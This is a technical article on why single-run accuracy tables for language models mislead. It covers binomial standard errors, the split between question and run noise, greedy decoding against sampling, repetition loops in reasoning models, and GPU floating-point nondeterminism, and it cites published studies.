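# Why single-run accuracy tables for language models can mislead: greedy decoding, random seeds, model families and leaked test questions

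## What one number in an accuracy table measures

Large language models are programs that continue text, and researchers compare them mainly by testing them on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring answers, and a model's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. Well-known benchmarks cover school arithmetic, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and fixing bugs in real software. Developers announce new models with tables of accuracies, and outside groups maintain leaderboards, which are published tables that rank models by benchmark score.

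Most single-run accuracy tables give one number per model and benchmark, without an error bar, and readers assume that the model with the higher number is better. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, calls this the dominant practice. The number depends on the model, but also on how the evaluator prompted and scored it, and on chance, both in which answers the model generated and in which questions the benchmark included.

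### From a question to a percentage

A cell in an accuracy table might read 28.7%, the score of a small model on 30 competition problems. That score is produced by an evaluation harness, the software that prompts a model, extracts its answers and scores them. The harness first builds a prompt around the first problem, typically adding an instruction to reason step by step and give the final answer in a set form. If the developer trained the model to follow instructions, the harness also adds the chat template, the markers that separated the user's words from the model's reply in its training data. Templates differ between model families, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. A family is a group of models from one developer that share a design and most of their training data. A base model, which has learned only to continue text, can often do without a template. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language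 Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) compared results on mathematics problems with and without templates, and the instruction-trained models consistently lost accuracy without them.

Even a multiple-choice test leaves room for such choices. GPQA Diamond has 198 hard science questions with four options each. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, lists four public implementations of the test in its essay *Why benchmarking is hard*. No two use the same prompt, and their default temperatures are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

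A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score zᵢ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns these scores into probabilities proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at T = 1, they have 78%, 20% and 2% at T = 0.5, and the first token's probability approaches 100% as T approaches 0. In greedy decoding, which evaluators write as temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token. In sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Evaluators who sample often add a top-p setting, which keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With top-p at 0.8 and T = 1, the software would drop the 10% token and draw between the other two at odds of two to one.

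The model computes each token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated, so sampling one different token early on can lead to a different argument and a different answer. The sampling uses a random number generator that starts from a number called the seed, and a different seed gives a different set of sampled answers. A run is one pass of the model over all the questions.

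Generation stops when the model emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. The limit matters most for models that write long chains of reasoning, because a response that is cut off usually contains no final answer and counts as wrong. Hochlehnert and colleagues collected the settings used for published scores on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics test. Length limits ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, temperatures from 0 to 0.7, and the number of runs per score from 1 to 64. Epoch AI also found that some companies that host open models cut responses off below the limit it had requested.

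The harness now has to find the answer in a long stretch of reasoning and compare it with the reference, and either step can fail on a correct answer. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran a widely used leaderboard whose mathematics test required a fixed closing sentence ending in "I hope it is correct". Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) documents that the leaderboard's code also treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers. Coding benchmarks avoid this problem by running the model's program against a set of tests.

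Each question is scored 1 or 0, and the mean of these scores is the run's accuracy. Averaging over several runs with different seeds gives a better estimate of pass@1, the probability that one attempt is correct. Some tables label this average avg@k, where k is the number of runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) observe in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that papers often label the result of a single run pass@1.

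### The standard error of one run

Suppose the n questions are independent draws from a large pool of similar questions, and the model has probability p of solving a randomly drawn one. The number of correct answers then follows a binomial distribution. The standard error of the accuracy, the typical distance between a measured score and the value it estimates, is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error next to every score. For three common benchmark sizes it comes to:

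| Questions | Benchmarks of this size | Standard error at 50% accuracy | Standard error at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.1 points | 5.5 points |
| 500 | MATH-500 (mathematics), SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 2.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 1,319 | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the measured accuracy. At 50% accuracy, that is 18 percentage points each way for 30 questions, 4.4 for 500 and 2.7 for 1,319. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

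Even these intervals are too narrow on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small evaluations with known true accuracies. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when a model gets every question right or every question wrong, so a model that solves all 30 problems gets a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the replacements they recommend, runs from 88.6% to 100% in that case.

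Assuming that questions are independent can cause larger errors. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each arithmetic template. Over repeated draws, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. The usual formula gave intervals of nearly the same width for both. A model tends to get variants of the same template right or wrong together, so the ten-template test is closer in effective size to 10 questions than to 100.

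### Which questions, which run

The binomial formula lumps the two kinds of luck together. To separate them, let pᵢ be the chance that the model solves question i on one attempt. Another set of questions would have had other values of pᵢ. Another seed would have turned the same pᵢ into a different string of ones and zeros. For a score averaged over K runs, the law of total variance gives

Var(score) = [ Var(pᵢ) + E(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / K ] / n.

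The first term measures how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model. The second is the average variance of a single attempt, divided by the number of runs, K. When K = 1, the two terms add up to p(1 − p), where p is the mean of the pᵢ, and the standard error is again the binomial one. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the two terms data noise and prediction noise.

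At one extreme, if a model had the same 28.7% chance of solving each of 30 questions, all the error would come from the run, and a new seed could easily move the score by 8 points. At the other, if it always solved the same questions and always failed the rest, every run would give the same score. The total error would be about as large, but all of it would come from the choice of questions.

Real models fall in between. The cell that reads 28.7% comes from Hochlehnert and colleagues, who ran one small reasoning model on AIME 2024 with ten seeds and found a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The total error of a single run is √(0.287 × 0.713 / 30), or 8.26 points. Variances add and standard deviations do not, so the question part is √(8.26² − 4.8²), about 6.7 points. Ten runs shrink only the run part, to 4.8/√10, or 1.5 points:

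| Runs | Error as a score for these 30 questions | Error as a score for questions of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 points | 8.3 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 6.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.7 points |

The 4.8 is a rough estimate, because ten runs are compatible with a true spread anywhere from about 3.3 points to nearly the full 8.3. Wang shows that computing the variance for each question and then averaging gives a much steadier estimate from the same runs.

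A claim about the 30 problems of AIME 2024 needs the first column, and a claim about skill at competition mathematics, which is what most readers of a table have in mind, needs the second. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, treat these as separate targets, benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Two models may differ significantly in the first but not in the second, according to NIST's summary of the report, *New Report*. Because every run used the same questions, close agreement between runs is not evidence of a small error in the second column.

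A common mistake is to treat the 300 answers from ten runs as answers to 300 separate questions. This gives a standard error of 2.6 points, which is too large for accuracy on the fixed set of questions and far too small for accuracy on new ones. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the same effect on programming puzzles. The interval computed from pooled answers was about twice the correct width for the fixed set of puzzles and about half the correct width for new ones.

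How much repetition helps with the second column depends on how many questions a model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. In Miller's hypothetical test, where the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the run part makes up two thirds of the variance, and four runs cut the total variance in half. Zhou and colleagues found less to gain when they gave 99 recent puzzles to 16 models, five times each, at temperature 0.3. On average, a model got the same result all five times on about 80% of the puzzles. Unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for new puzzles by 14% for the median model, 19% for the model at 28.7%, and 23% at most. Results can vary more between runs on long software tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3-32B ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and found a mean of 23.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs. The binomial error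 is 1.9 points, and repetition could reduce it by nearly a third, to the roughly 1.3 points that come from the choice of tasks.

Greedy decoding removes the run term without repeated runs, but Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose. In his example with evenly spread pᵢ, where the model answers true/false questions in one token, greedy decoding turns every pᵢ above one half into 1 and every pᵢ below it into 0. The run term falls from 1/6 to zero, but the question term rises from 1/12 to 1/4. A single greedy run is therefore exactly as uncertain as a single sampled run, and repeating it doesn't reduce the uncertainty. Greedy decoding can also change the expected score. If the pᵢ are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, expected accuracy is 67% with sampling and 75% with greedy decoding.

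### Noise and bias

For anyone who wants to know how the model performs when it samples, that 8-point shift is bias, which pushes the score the same way every time. The two terms of the variance formula describe noise, which differs from draw to draw and averages out over enough draws. More runs reduce the run term, and more questions reduce both. Repetition doesn't reduce bias, but it does shrink the noise, which can make a wrong score look reliable.

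In 2024, Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got a mean of 55%, plus or minus 3, over 16 runs. More runs would not have closed that gap. Epoch AI attributed it to evaluation settings, but said the exact cause is hard to trace because evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature.

Bias distorts a ranking most when it affects some model families more than others. In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the code that read models' answers for its leaderboard and re-evaluated all 3,751 models on 1,324 hard mathematics problems. The average score rose by 4.66 points. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, because these models usually put the final answer in a typeset box that the old code could not read. More runs with the old code would not have corrected the ranking.

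Using the same settings for every model does not guarantee a fair comparison, because a prompt or temperature that suits one model family can lower another's score. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, recommends always scoring all models the same way. It allows prompts and sampling settings to differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best.

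Whether an error counts as noise or bias can depend on what the evaluator varies. If the evaluator uses one fixed prompt, the error from an unlucky wording is a bias. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats the wording as another random draw with its own share of the variance. An evaluator can then reduce this error like any other noise, by averaging over many equivalent prompts.

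Averaging of this kind does not remove the effect of contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers, exact or rephrased, in a model's training data. A model that has memorised a question has a higher pᵢ on it in every run and probably under most prompts. As pᵢ approaches 1, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) approaches 0, so scores on a leaked test can vary less from run to run than scores on a clean one. Comparing two models question by question removes much of the random variation that comes from the choice of questions, but it removes the effect of a leak only if both models gained equally from it.

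## Greedy decoding against sampling: the same models in a different order

In 2024, evaluators preferred greedy decoding for mathematics and coding tests because it seemed to treat every model alike. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared it with sampling on seven chat models and seven benchmarks. Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding and 16 to 128 times with sampling. The sampling used temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0, which leave the model's probabilities unchanged. Greedy decoding usually gave the higher score, but sampling lowered some models' scores so much more than others' that the ranking changed.

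The table shows three of the benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU-Redux (3,000 multiple-choice knowledge questions with corrected answers) and HumanEval (164 programming problems). Each cell gives the greedy score, then the sampled average.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU-Redux | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84.5 / 83.8 | 82.6 / 82.4 | 89.6 / 84.1 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 85.4 / 81.7 | 83.2 / 82.2 | 64.6 / 49.3 |
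| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.9 / 81.0 | 65.5 / 64.3 | 55.5 / 36.4 |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 74.5 / 73.1 | 52.1 / 49.6 | 48.2 / 35.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 83.5 / 72.0 | 64.4 / 61.7 | 67.7 / 48.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.6 / 64.4 | 47.8 / 50.7 | 58.5 / 31.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.9 / 42.0 | 49.7 / 48.4 | 37.8 / 25.9 |

On GSM8K, switching from greedy decoding to sampling lowered Qwen2-7B's score by 11.5 points and Llama-3-8B's by only 3.2, so Qwen's lead over Llama shrank from 15.9 points to 7.6. Qwen2-7B also fell from third place to fifth. On MMLU-Redux, Mistral-7B was 1.9 points ahead of Llama-3-8B with greedy decoding and 2.3 points behind it with sampling. On HumanEval, Llama-3-8B went from 3.0 points ahead of Yi-1.5-9B to 4.6 points behind. On both GSM8K and MMLU-Redux, whether Yi-1.5-34B or GPT-4-Turbo came first depended on the decoding method.

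The order also changed on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares each model's answers to 500 technical requests with a baseline model's answers. With greedy decoding, Qwen2-7B had a win rate of 23.7% and Llama-3-8B had 23.5%. With sampling, Llama-3-8B led by 18.4% to 16.1%.

Some of these reversals are better supported than others. A lead of 0.2 points on Arena-Hard is effectively a tie. Llama's greedy lead over Yi-1.5-9B on HumanEval is five problems out of 164, too few to show that it is better at programming in general. But the reversal on those 164 problems is well established, because an average over 128 runs has an error of less than half a point.

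A single sampled run would have been unreliable. Qwen2-7B's best and worst HumanEval runs were 27.4 points apart. Llama-3-8B's GSM8K runs had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. At that accuracy, independent draws on 1,319 questions could produce a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points, so something in the set-up must have shifted many answers in a run together. The paper also gives Qwen2-7B's greedy score on MMLU-Redux as 64.4 in one table and 61.0 in another, though the model ranks fourth either way.

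### What temperature 1.0 does to a long answer

Multiple-choice scores changed least. No model's MMLU-Redux score changed by more than 2.9 points, while HumanEval losses ranged from 5.5 to 26.7 points. Song and colleagues attribute this to the small number of possible answers. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an option, so sampling could change the reasoning, but many different chains of reasoning lead to the same option, whereas a single wrong line in a program usually makes it fail its tests.

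Small risks at each token add up quickly. Suppose, as a made-up example, that sampling has a 0.2% chance at every token of picking one that ruins the answer, and that greedy decoding never does. Over an answer of 150 tokens, about the length of GPT-4-Turbo's GSM8K solutions, sampling then has a 0.998¹⁵⁰, or 74%, chance of avoiding such a token. On a test with four options, a quarter of the ruined answers would still be right by luck, which brings the score to 81%.

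Lowering the temperature removes most of this loss. If a single wrong token has the 0.2% probability and the correct token has the rest, a temperature of 0.6 cuts the risk per token to about 0.003% and the share of ruined answers from 26% to 0.5%. A top-p of 0.95 would exclude the wrong token. The 2024 comparison therefore tested greedy decoding against a form of sampling that was unusually prone to these errors.

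*The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) tested whether nested expressions survive a round trip through text, using Microsoft's Phi-4, a model that doesn't produce long reasoning, at eleven temperatures with five seeds each. Accuracy was 35.7% with greedy decoding, 30.7% at temperature 0.4 and 13.9% at temperature 1.0. It fell most for the most deeply nested expressions, as one would expect if the risk of error accumulates.

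Sampling also lowers the scores of small models more. In Song and colleagues' GSM8K results, the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 scored 55% lower with sampling than with greedy decoding, the 1.5-billion version 42% lower and the 7-billion version 14% lower. The gap between the two larger versions was 20 points with greedy decoding and 36 with sampling.

A model can score higher with greedy decoding without reasoning better. Song and colleagues illustrate the advantage of greedy decoding with a GSM8K question that Qwen2-7B answered correctly with greedy decoding, while 89% of its 128 sampled answers were wrong. Ten karate classes cost $60 in total, and a boy's parents will not pay again if the price exceeds $10 per class attended. He can miss four, because attending six brings the price to $10 each. The greedy answer reached four by subtracting the $6 price of a class from the $10 limit,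 which makes no sense. A model that had memorised the answer could also give the correct number after a bad argument.

### How greedy decoding gets stuck

The results changed with reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Light-R1* (2025), which describes the training of several such models, reports that they generally do better with sampling than with greedy decoding. The main reason is that greedy decoding can make them get stuck repeating the same text.

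*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) explains how a loop can start. At some points in a solution, the model can either restate something it has already established or take the next step. Restating is easy to learn, but the next step is hard, and the model has not learned to pick out the right one from, say, five candidates. Suppose that at such points the training texts took the next step 70% of the time and restated something 30% of the time. A model that matches these frequencies gives restating a probability of 30% and splits the other 70% evenly among the five candidates, 14% each. Taking a next step is more than twice as likely overall, but greedy decoding picks the most likely single option, which is restating.

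The text then returns to the same point, where the probabilities are about the same, so greedy decoding makes the same choice again. To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained a small model from scratch to search for a goal in a simple branching graph, with the frequencies above. With greedy decoding, the model went back and forth between the start and the branching point, and reached the goal 5% of the time. Picking a branch at random would have reached it 20% of the time.

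Loops can arise even when no step is hard to learn. In the training texts for a second experiment, each of the five branches was taken equally often, and the search started again after each wrong one. The trained model gave some branches slightly higher probabilities than others, and these differences persisted, so the top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. Greedy decoding kept going down the same wrong branches and found the goal 44% of the time, compared with about 99% for sampling.

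Pipis and colleagues found that the longer a model repeats itself, the more likely it is to continue. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes the same feedback in deployed systems, where greedy decoding continues the repetition until the response reaches the token limit. The response then usually counts as wrong.

With sampling, the model has a chance to leave the loop on every pass. In the example with five candidates, the probability of going back five times in a row is 0.2% at temperature 1.0, 1.2% at 0.6 and 59% at 0.2, compared with 100% under greedy decoding. These figures leave out the strengthening effect, which makes the loop harder to leave the longer it continues.

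Pipis and colleagues measured how often open reasoning models loop on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if some passage of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B looped in 76% of its responses, the 32-billion-parameter model of the same series in 37%, and Qwen's QwQ-32B in 4%. Most models looped more on harder problems. The ordinary instruction-trained versions of Phi-4 and some Qwen2.5 models hardly looped. A leaderboard that uses greedy decoding therefore ranks reasoning models partly by how prone they are to looping.

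Raising the temperature does not supply the step the model is missing. In one case, Pipis and colleagues cut off a small model's solution just before its final loop and sampled 50 continuations at each of two temperatures. One continuation contained a useful new idea at temperature 0.7, and eight did at 1.0. From the same starting text, the larger model that the small model had learned from produced 34 such continuations at 0.7 and 32 at 1.0.

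Software can also penalise tokens that have already appeared, but mathematical solutions need to repeat numbers and conditions. In Song and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B scored best on GSM8K with a setting that slightly encouraged repetition, and its accuracy fell as the penalty rose.

### A loss of 15 points, and a shorter token limit

*Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (Jiang, Bao and colleagues, October 2026) shows how far apart the results of greedy decoding and sampling can be for the same small models. The paper studies how to choose problems for training, and an appendix repeats its main results with greedy decoding. The two models are DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (R1-Distill below), which writes long chains of reasoning, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model for mathematics. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.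 Sampling used temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and four answers per problem. The trained versions went through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on 1,389 problems.

| Model | Sampled | Greedy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill | 53.6 | 38.7 | −14.9 |
| R1-Distill, trained further | 56.6 | 46.1 | −10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 19.9 | 22.8 | +2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, trained further | 40.1 | 41.8 | +1.7 |

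With sampling, the original R1-Distill was 13.5 points ahead of the further-trained Qwen model. With greedy decoding it was 3.1 points behind.

R1-Distill also had a lower token limit in the greedy runs, at 12,288 per answer compared with 32,768 when it sampled, while Qwen2.5-Math had 2,688 in both. Some of R1-Distill's greedy answers may have run out of tokens. If any of them would have been correct under the higher limit, the 14.9 points overstate the effect of greedy decoding.

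Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to repetition. On the problems they considered for training, 22.5% of R1-Distill's greedy responses ended in a word-for-word loop, and a larger token limit would probably not have helped those. Pipis and colleagues measured 76% for the same model on AIME, with more than twice as many tokens, which also suggests that loops account for much of the loss. A greedy run at 32,768 tokens would show how much.

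A model's rate of looping alone does not predict whether greedy decoding will lower its score, though. Qwen2.5-Math looped in 21.3% of its responses, almost as often as R1-Distill, but scored slightly higher with greedy decoding than with sampling. Perhaps it looped mostly on problems it would have failed anyway, and greedy decoding helped on the others.

The decoding method also affects how effective training appears. Further training raised R1-Distill's average by 3.0 points when tested with sampling and by 7.4 when tested with greedy decoding. The training allowed responses of up to 12,288 tokens, the same limit as the greedy test, so the model may partly have learned to finish within that limit. The greedy comparison is also noisier. Jiang and colleagues trained each version four times with different seeds. Across these copies, the standard deviation of R1-Distill's average was at most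 1.7 points with sampling but reached 9.6 with greedy decoding. Some of that increase comes from taking one answer per problem instead of four.

### What developers recommend

DeepSeek's model card for R1 recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, ideally 0.6, to prevent endless repetition, and explicitly applies this advice to benchmarking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a pass@1 score of 79.8% for the model on AIME 2024. According to *Light-R1*, DeepSeek estimated pass@1 from 64 responses per question. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) credits DeepSeek with observing that sampling at a moderate temperature reduces repetition and so improves reasoning.

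Qwen's *Quickstart* warns users "DO NOT use greedy decoding" for Qwen3 in thinking mode. In this mode, the model reasons at length before answering. The guide gives lower performance and endless repetition as the reasons, and the model card reproduced in NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* has the same warning. The recommended settings are temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 in thinking mode, and temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.8 when the same model answers without extended reasoning.

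Recommended sampling settings also change between model generations. Together AI, a company that hosts open models, reports that DeepSeek recommends temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0 for its V4 Pro. The chat models of 2024 did much worse at these same settings. Whether a temperature is too high depends on how sharply training has concentrated the model's probabilities.

### The case for greedy decoding

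The clearest argument for greedy decoding is that it takes less compute. In *Light-R1*'s tests, repeated evaluations of the same model differed by more than 3 points when each used 16 or fewer responses per question, and by about 1 point when each used 64. For the 30 problems of AIME 2024, 64 responses per question means generating 1,920 long responses, compared with 30 for greedy decoding.

These numbers overstate the saving if the model loops, because each looping response runs to the token limit. When Jiang and colleagues had R1-Distill write one greedy response to each of 1,389 problems, 61% of the 10 million tokens were in responses that never finished.

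Greedy results should also be easier to repeat, since there is no seed to record. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* used greedy decoding in its main experiments partly for this reason, even though sampling raised the scores of both its own model and the model it started from. In practice, greedy decoding does not always give the same output. When Pipis and colleagues had QwQ-32B continue the same text five times with greedy decoding, they got two different solutions, only one of them correct. As Miller's example showed, a repeatable score can also be just as uncertain an estimate of general skill as one that varies between runs.

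Some coding results suggest that the choice between greedy decoding and sampling hardly matters. In *EVALOOOP*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) had each of 96 models write a program, describe it in words, write a new program from the description, and repeat until a program failed its tests. They ranked the models by how many rounds their programs kept passing. When they changed the temperature or the prompt, the new rankings had a Spearman correlation above 0.95 with the original, where 1 means an identical order.

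That is good evidence that changing the decoding setting won't turn a weak model into a strong one. It is much weaker evidence that models next to each other in a table will keep their order. The models ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, and such large differences in ability keep the rank correlation high. In a list of 96 models, a correlation of 0.95 still allows a typical move of almost nine places.

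Greedy decoding also gives only one candidate, which matters when a user can run a program, see it fail and ask for another. *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs* (2025) tested ChatGPT with repeated attempts at the same tasks. More attempts produced additional working programs at higher temperatures, but not at temperature 0. The paper describes a temperature of 1.2 as a good compromise between variety and correctness. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can solve a task within five tries learns little from its greedy answer.

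A better argument for greedy decoding applies when comparing a model before and after training. Training can make a model's probabilities sharper without changing which token comes first. If training doubled every score zᵢ, the new model at temperature 1.0 would behave exactly like the old one at 0.5. Its sampled accuracy could rise a good deal although it had learned nothing new, while its greedy answers would stay the same. Song and colleagues found that training on human preferences often reduces the variation between sampled runs, so the concern is realistic. For models that rarely loop, checking for this with a greedy score alongside the sampled one takes little extra compute.

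### One shared setting or each model's own

A shared setting stops an evaluator from tuning one model more carefully than another, but it can still hurt some models more than others. Temperature 1.0 lowered Qwen2-7B's score on GSM8K by 11.5 points and GPT-4-Turbo's by only 0.7. Greedy decoding, together with the shorter limit, lowered R1-Distill's score on a set of tests by 14.9 points and raised Qwen2.5-Math's by 2.9.

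Running each model with the settings its developer recommends avoids much of this bias and comes closer to what users get. For example, the recommended settings for Qwen3's thinking mode are also the defaults in the released files. Because the evaluator doesn't choose the settings, there is one fewer opportunity to favour a particular model.

Developers may have chosen their recommended settings because they scored best on popular benchmarks. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good settings once each on AIME 2024, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, as Hochlehnert and colleagues found for one small model. The best of the ten scores will be about 7 points too high on average. If the developer publishes that score, the table will include the error, but an independent run at the same setting would not have this upward bias. Recommended settings are therefore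 much safer in independent evaluations than in a developer's own table.

The recommended sampling settings may also be missing or unclear. In the Hugging Face discussion *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, the user PhilippeEiffel pointed out that the model card of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gives two settings for reasoning tasks without thinking mode. Both have temperature 1.0, but one has top-p 0.95 and the other has top-p 1.0, so an evaluator has to choose one and report which they used.

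Recommended settings are the fairer basis for a leaderboard that helps people choose a model, provided that the evaluator fixes them before seeing any scores and runs the models independently. All models should have the same token limit, and it should be high enough for the slowest one to finish. The table should also include the share of responses that hit the limit, because a low score caused by unfinished answers needs a different remedy from one caused by wrong answers.

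A shared setting makes more sense when users cannot change the temperature, or when the goal is to measure how well models perform at a particular temperature. Scores at a shared setting are also useful as a second column in a general leaderboard. If two models swap ranks between the columns, as Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B did on MMLU-Redux, the leaderboard should name the setting whenever it ranks one above the other.

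## Temperature 0 on twelve machine set-ups: why greedy runs still differ

Greedy decoding involves no random draws, so the same model should give the same answer to the same question every time. To test this, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and changed only the machine set-up. Their twelve set-ups covered every combination of the processor that runs the model (an NVIDIA A100 or L40S GPU), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size, which is the number of questions processed together (8, 16 or 32).

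They repeated the tests in the number formats BF16 and FP16, which use 16 bits per number, and FP32, which uses 32 and is more precise. BF16 is the common choice. The table gives the standard deviation of greedy accuracy across the twelve set-ups, in percentage points. Each cell shows AIME 2024 first, then MATH-500. The first two models are reasoning models from DeepSeek, and the other two answer without long reasoning.

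| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 / 1.04 | 5.74 / 1.12 | 0 / 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 / 1.59 | 6.00 / 0.73 | 0 / 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 / 0.83 | 0 / 0.36 | 0 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 / 0.94 | 1.30 / 0.34 | 0 / 0.13 |

A standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points corresponds to almost three of the 30 AIME problems. On the six A100 set-ups, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between 11 and 16 problems in BF16. In FP32, its output for each problem was identical on all twelve set-ups, so it solved 13 every time.

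A spread this large can reverse a ranking. When Yuan and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem in BF16, the two reasoning models averaged about 55% and 43%. If their greedy scores were also 12 points apart on average, the weaker model would score higher roughly one time in eight when each model was run once on a randomly picked set-up.

The non-reasoning models' scores varied much less on AIME, but they had little room to fall because these models solved only about 11% and 4% of the problems when sampling. MATH-500 is a better comparison because all four models solve a fair share of it. In BF16, the reasoning models' standard deviations on MATH-500 were 1.0 and 1.6 points, not far above the 0.8 and 0.9 of the others. With 500 questions, gains and losses on individual questions largely cancel out.

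### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers store such numbers with limited precision and round every result to the nearest number the format can hold. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 1/128 apart, or about 0.0078. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1:

- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is slightly closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the result is 1.0078.
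- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which rounds to 1 again.

In FP32, the steps are 65,536 times finer, and both orders give 1.0043.

To compute each token, a language model adds up long lists of numbers, in an order that depends on how the software divides the work. For example, if the software splits a layer over four GPUs instead of two, it adds up four partial results instead of two, which slightly changes the probabilities. On MATH-500, the probability of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's top token typically varied between set-ups by about 0.4 percentage points in BF16 and about 0.05 points in FP16.

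Such small changes matter when two candidate tokens are nearly tied. In one of the paper's examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word in each run, and the model then continued from different text.

Near-ties are common enough that almost every long answer reaches one. In BF16, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to 99.6% of the MATH-500 problems differed somewhere among the twelve set-ups, and the first difference came at token 65 on average. FP16 delayed it to token 395. A model that writes thousands of tokens can still change its reasoning after that point, which may be why FP16 did not reliably make the reasoning models' scores more stable. In FP32, only 5.8% of the answers differed, according to the paper's detailed results (its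 main text says 2.2%).

Most of these differences don't affect the score, because the model reaches the same answer in different words. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's text differed on 90% of the MATH-500 problems in BF16, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was less than a percentage point. Small differences can grow larger over long reasoning. On AIME, the standard deviation in the length of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to the same problem averaged about 9,200 tokens. Repetition loops probably contribute, since an answer that gets stuck in a loop on one set-up may finish normally on another.

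### Random threads or changing batch sizes

Rounding makes the result depend on the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues, like many others, attribute changes in that order to thread scheduling. A GPU runs many small tasks, called threads, in parallel. If it adds each result as soon as a thread finishes, the order can differ every time.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejected this explanation. When a GPU multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times, the results are identical to the last bit, although thousands of threads run in parallel. Some GPU operations depend on which thread finishes first, but a language model typically uses none of them when it generates text.

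Thinking Machines Lab instead attributes the differences to batch size. A server processes requests from many users together in batches. Its kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication, divide up their sums differently for large and small batches. The same question can therefore get different probabilities when the server is busy than when it is quiet. The server would repeat its answers exactly if it received the same set of requests, but users can't control what others send.

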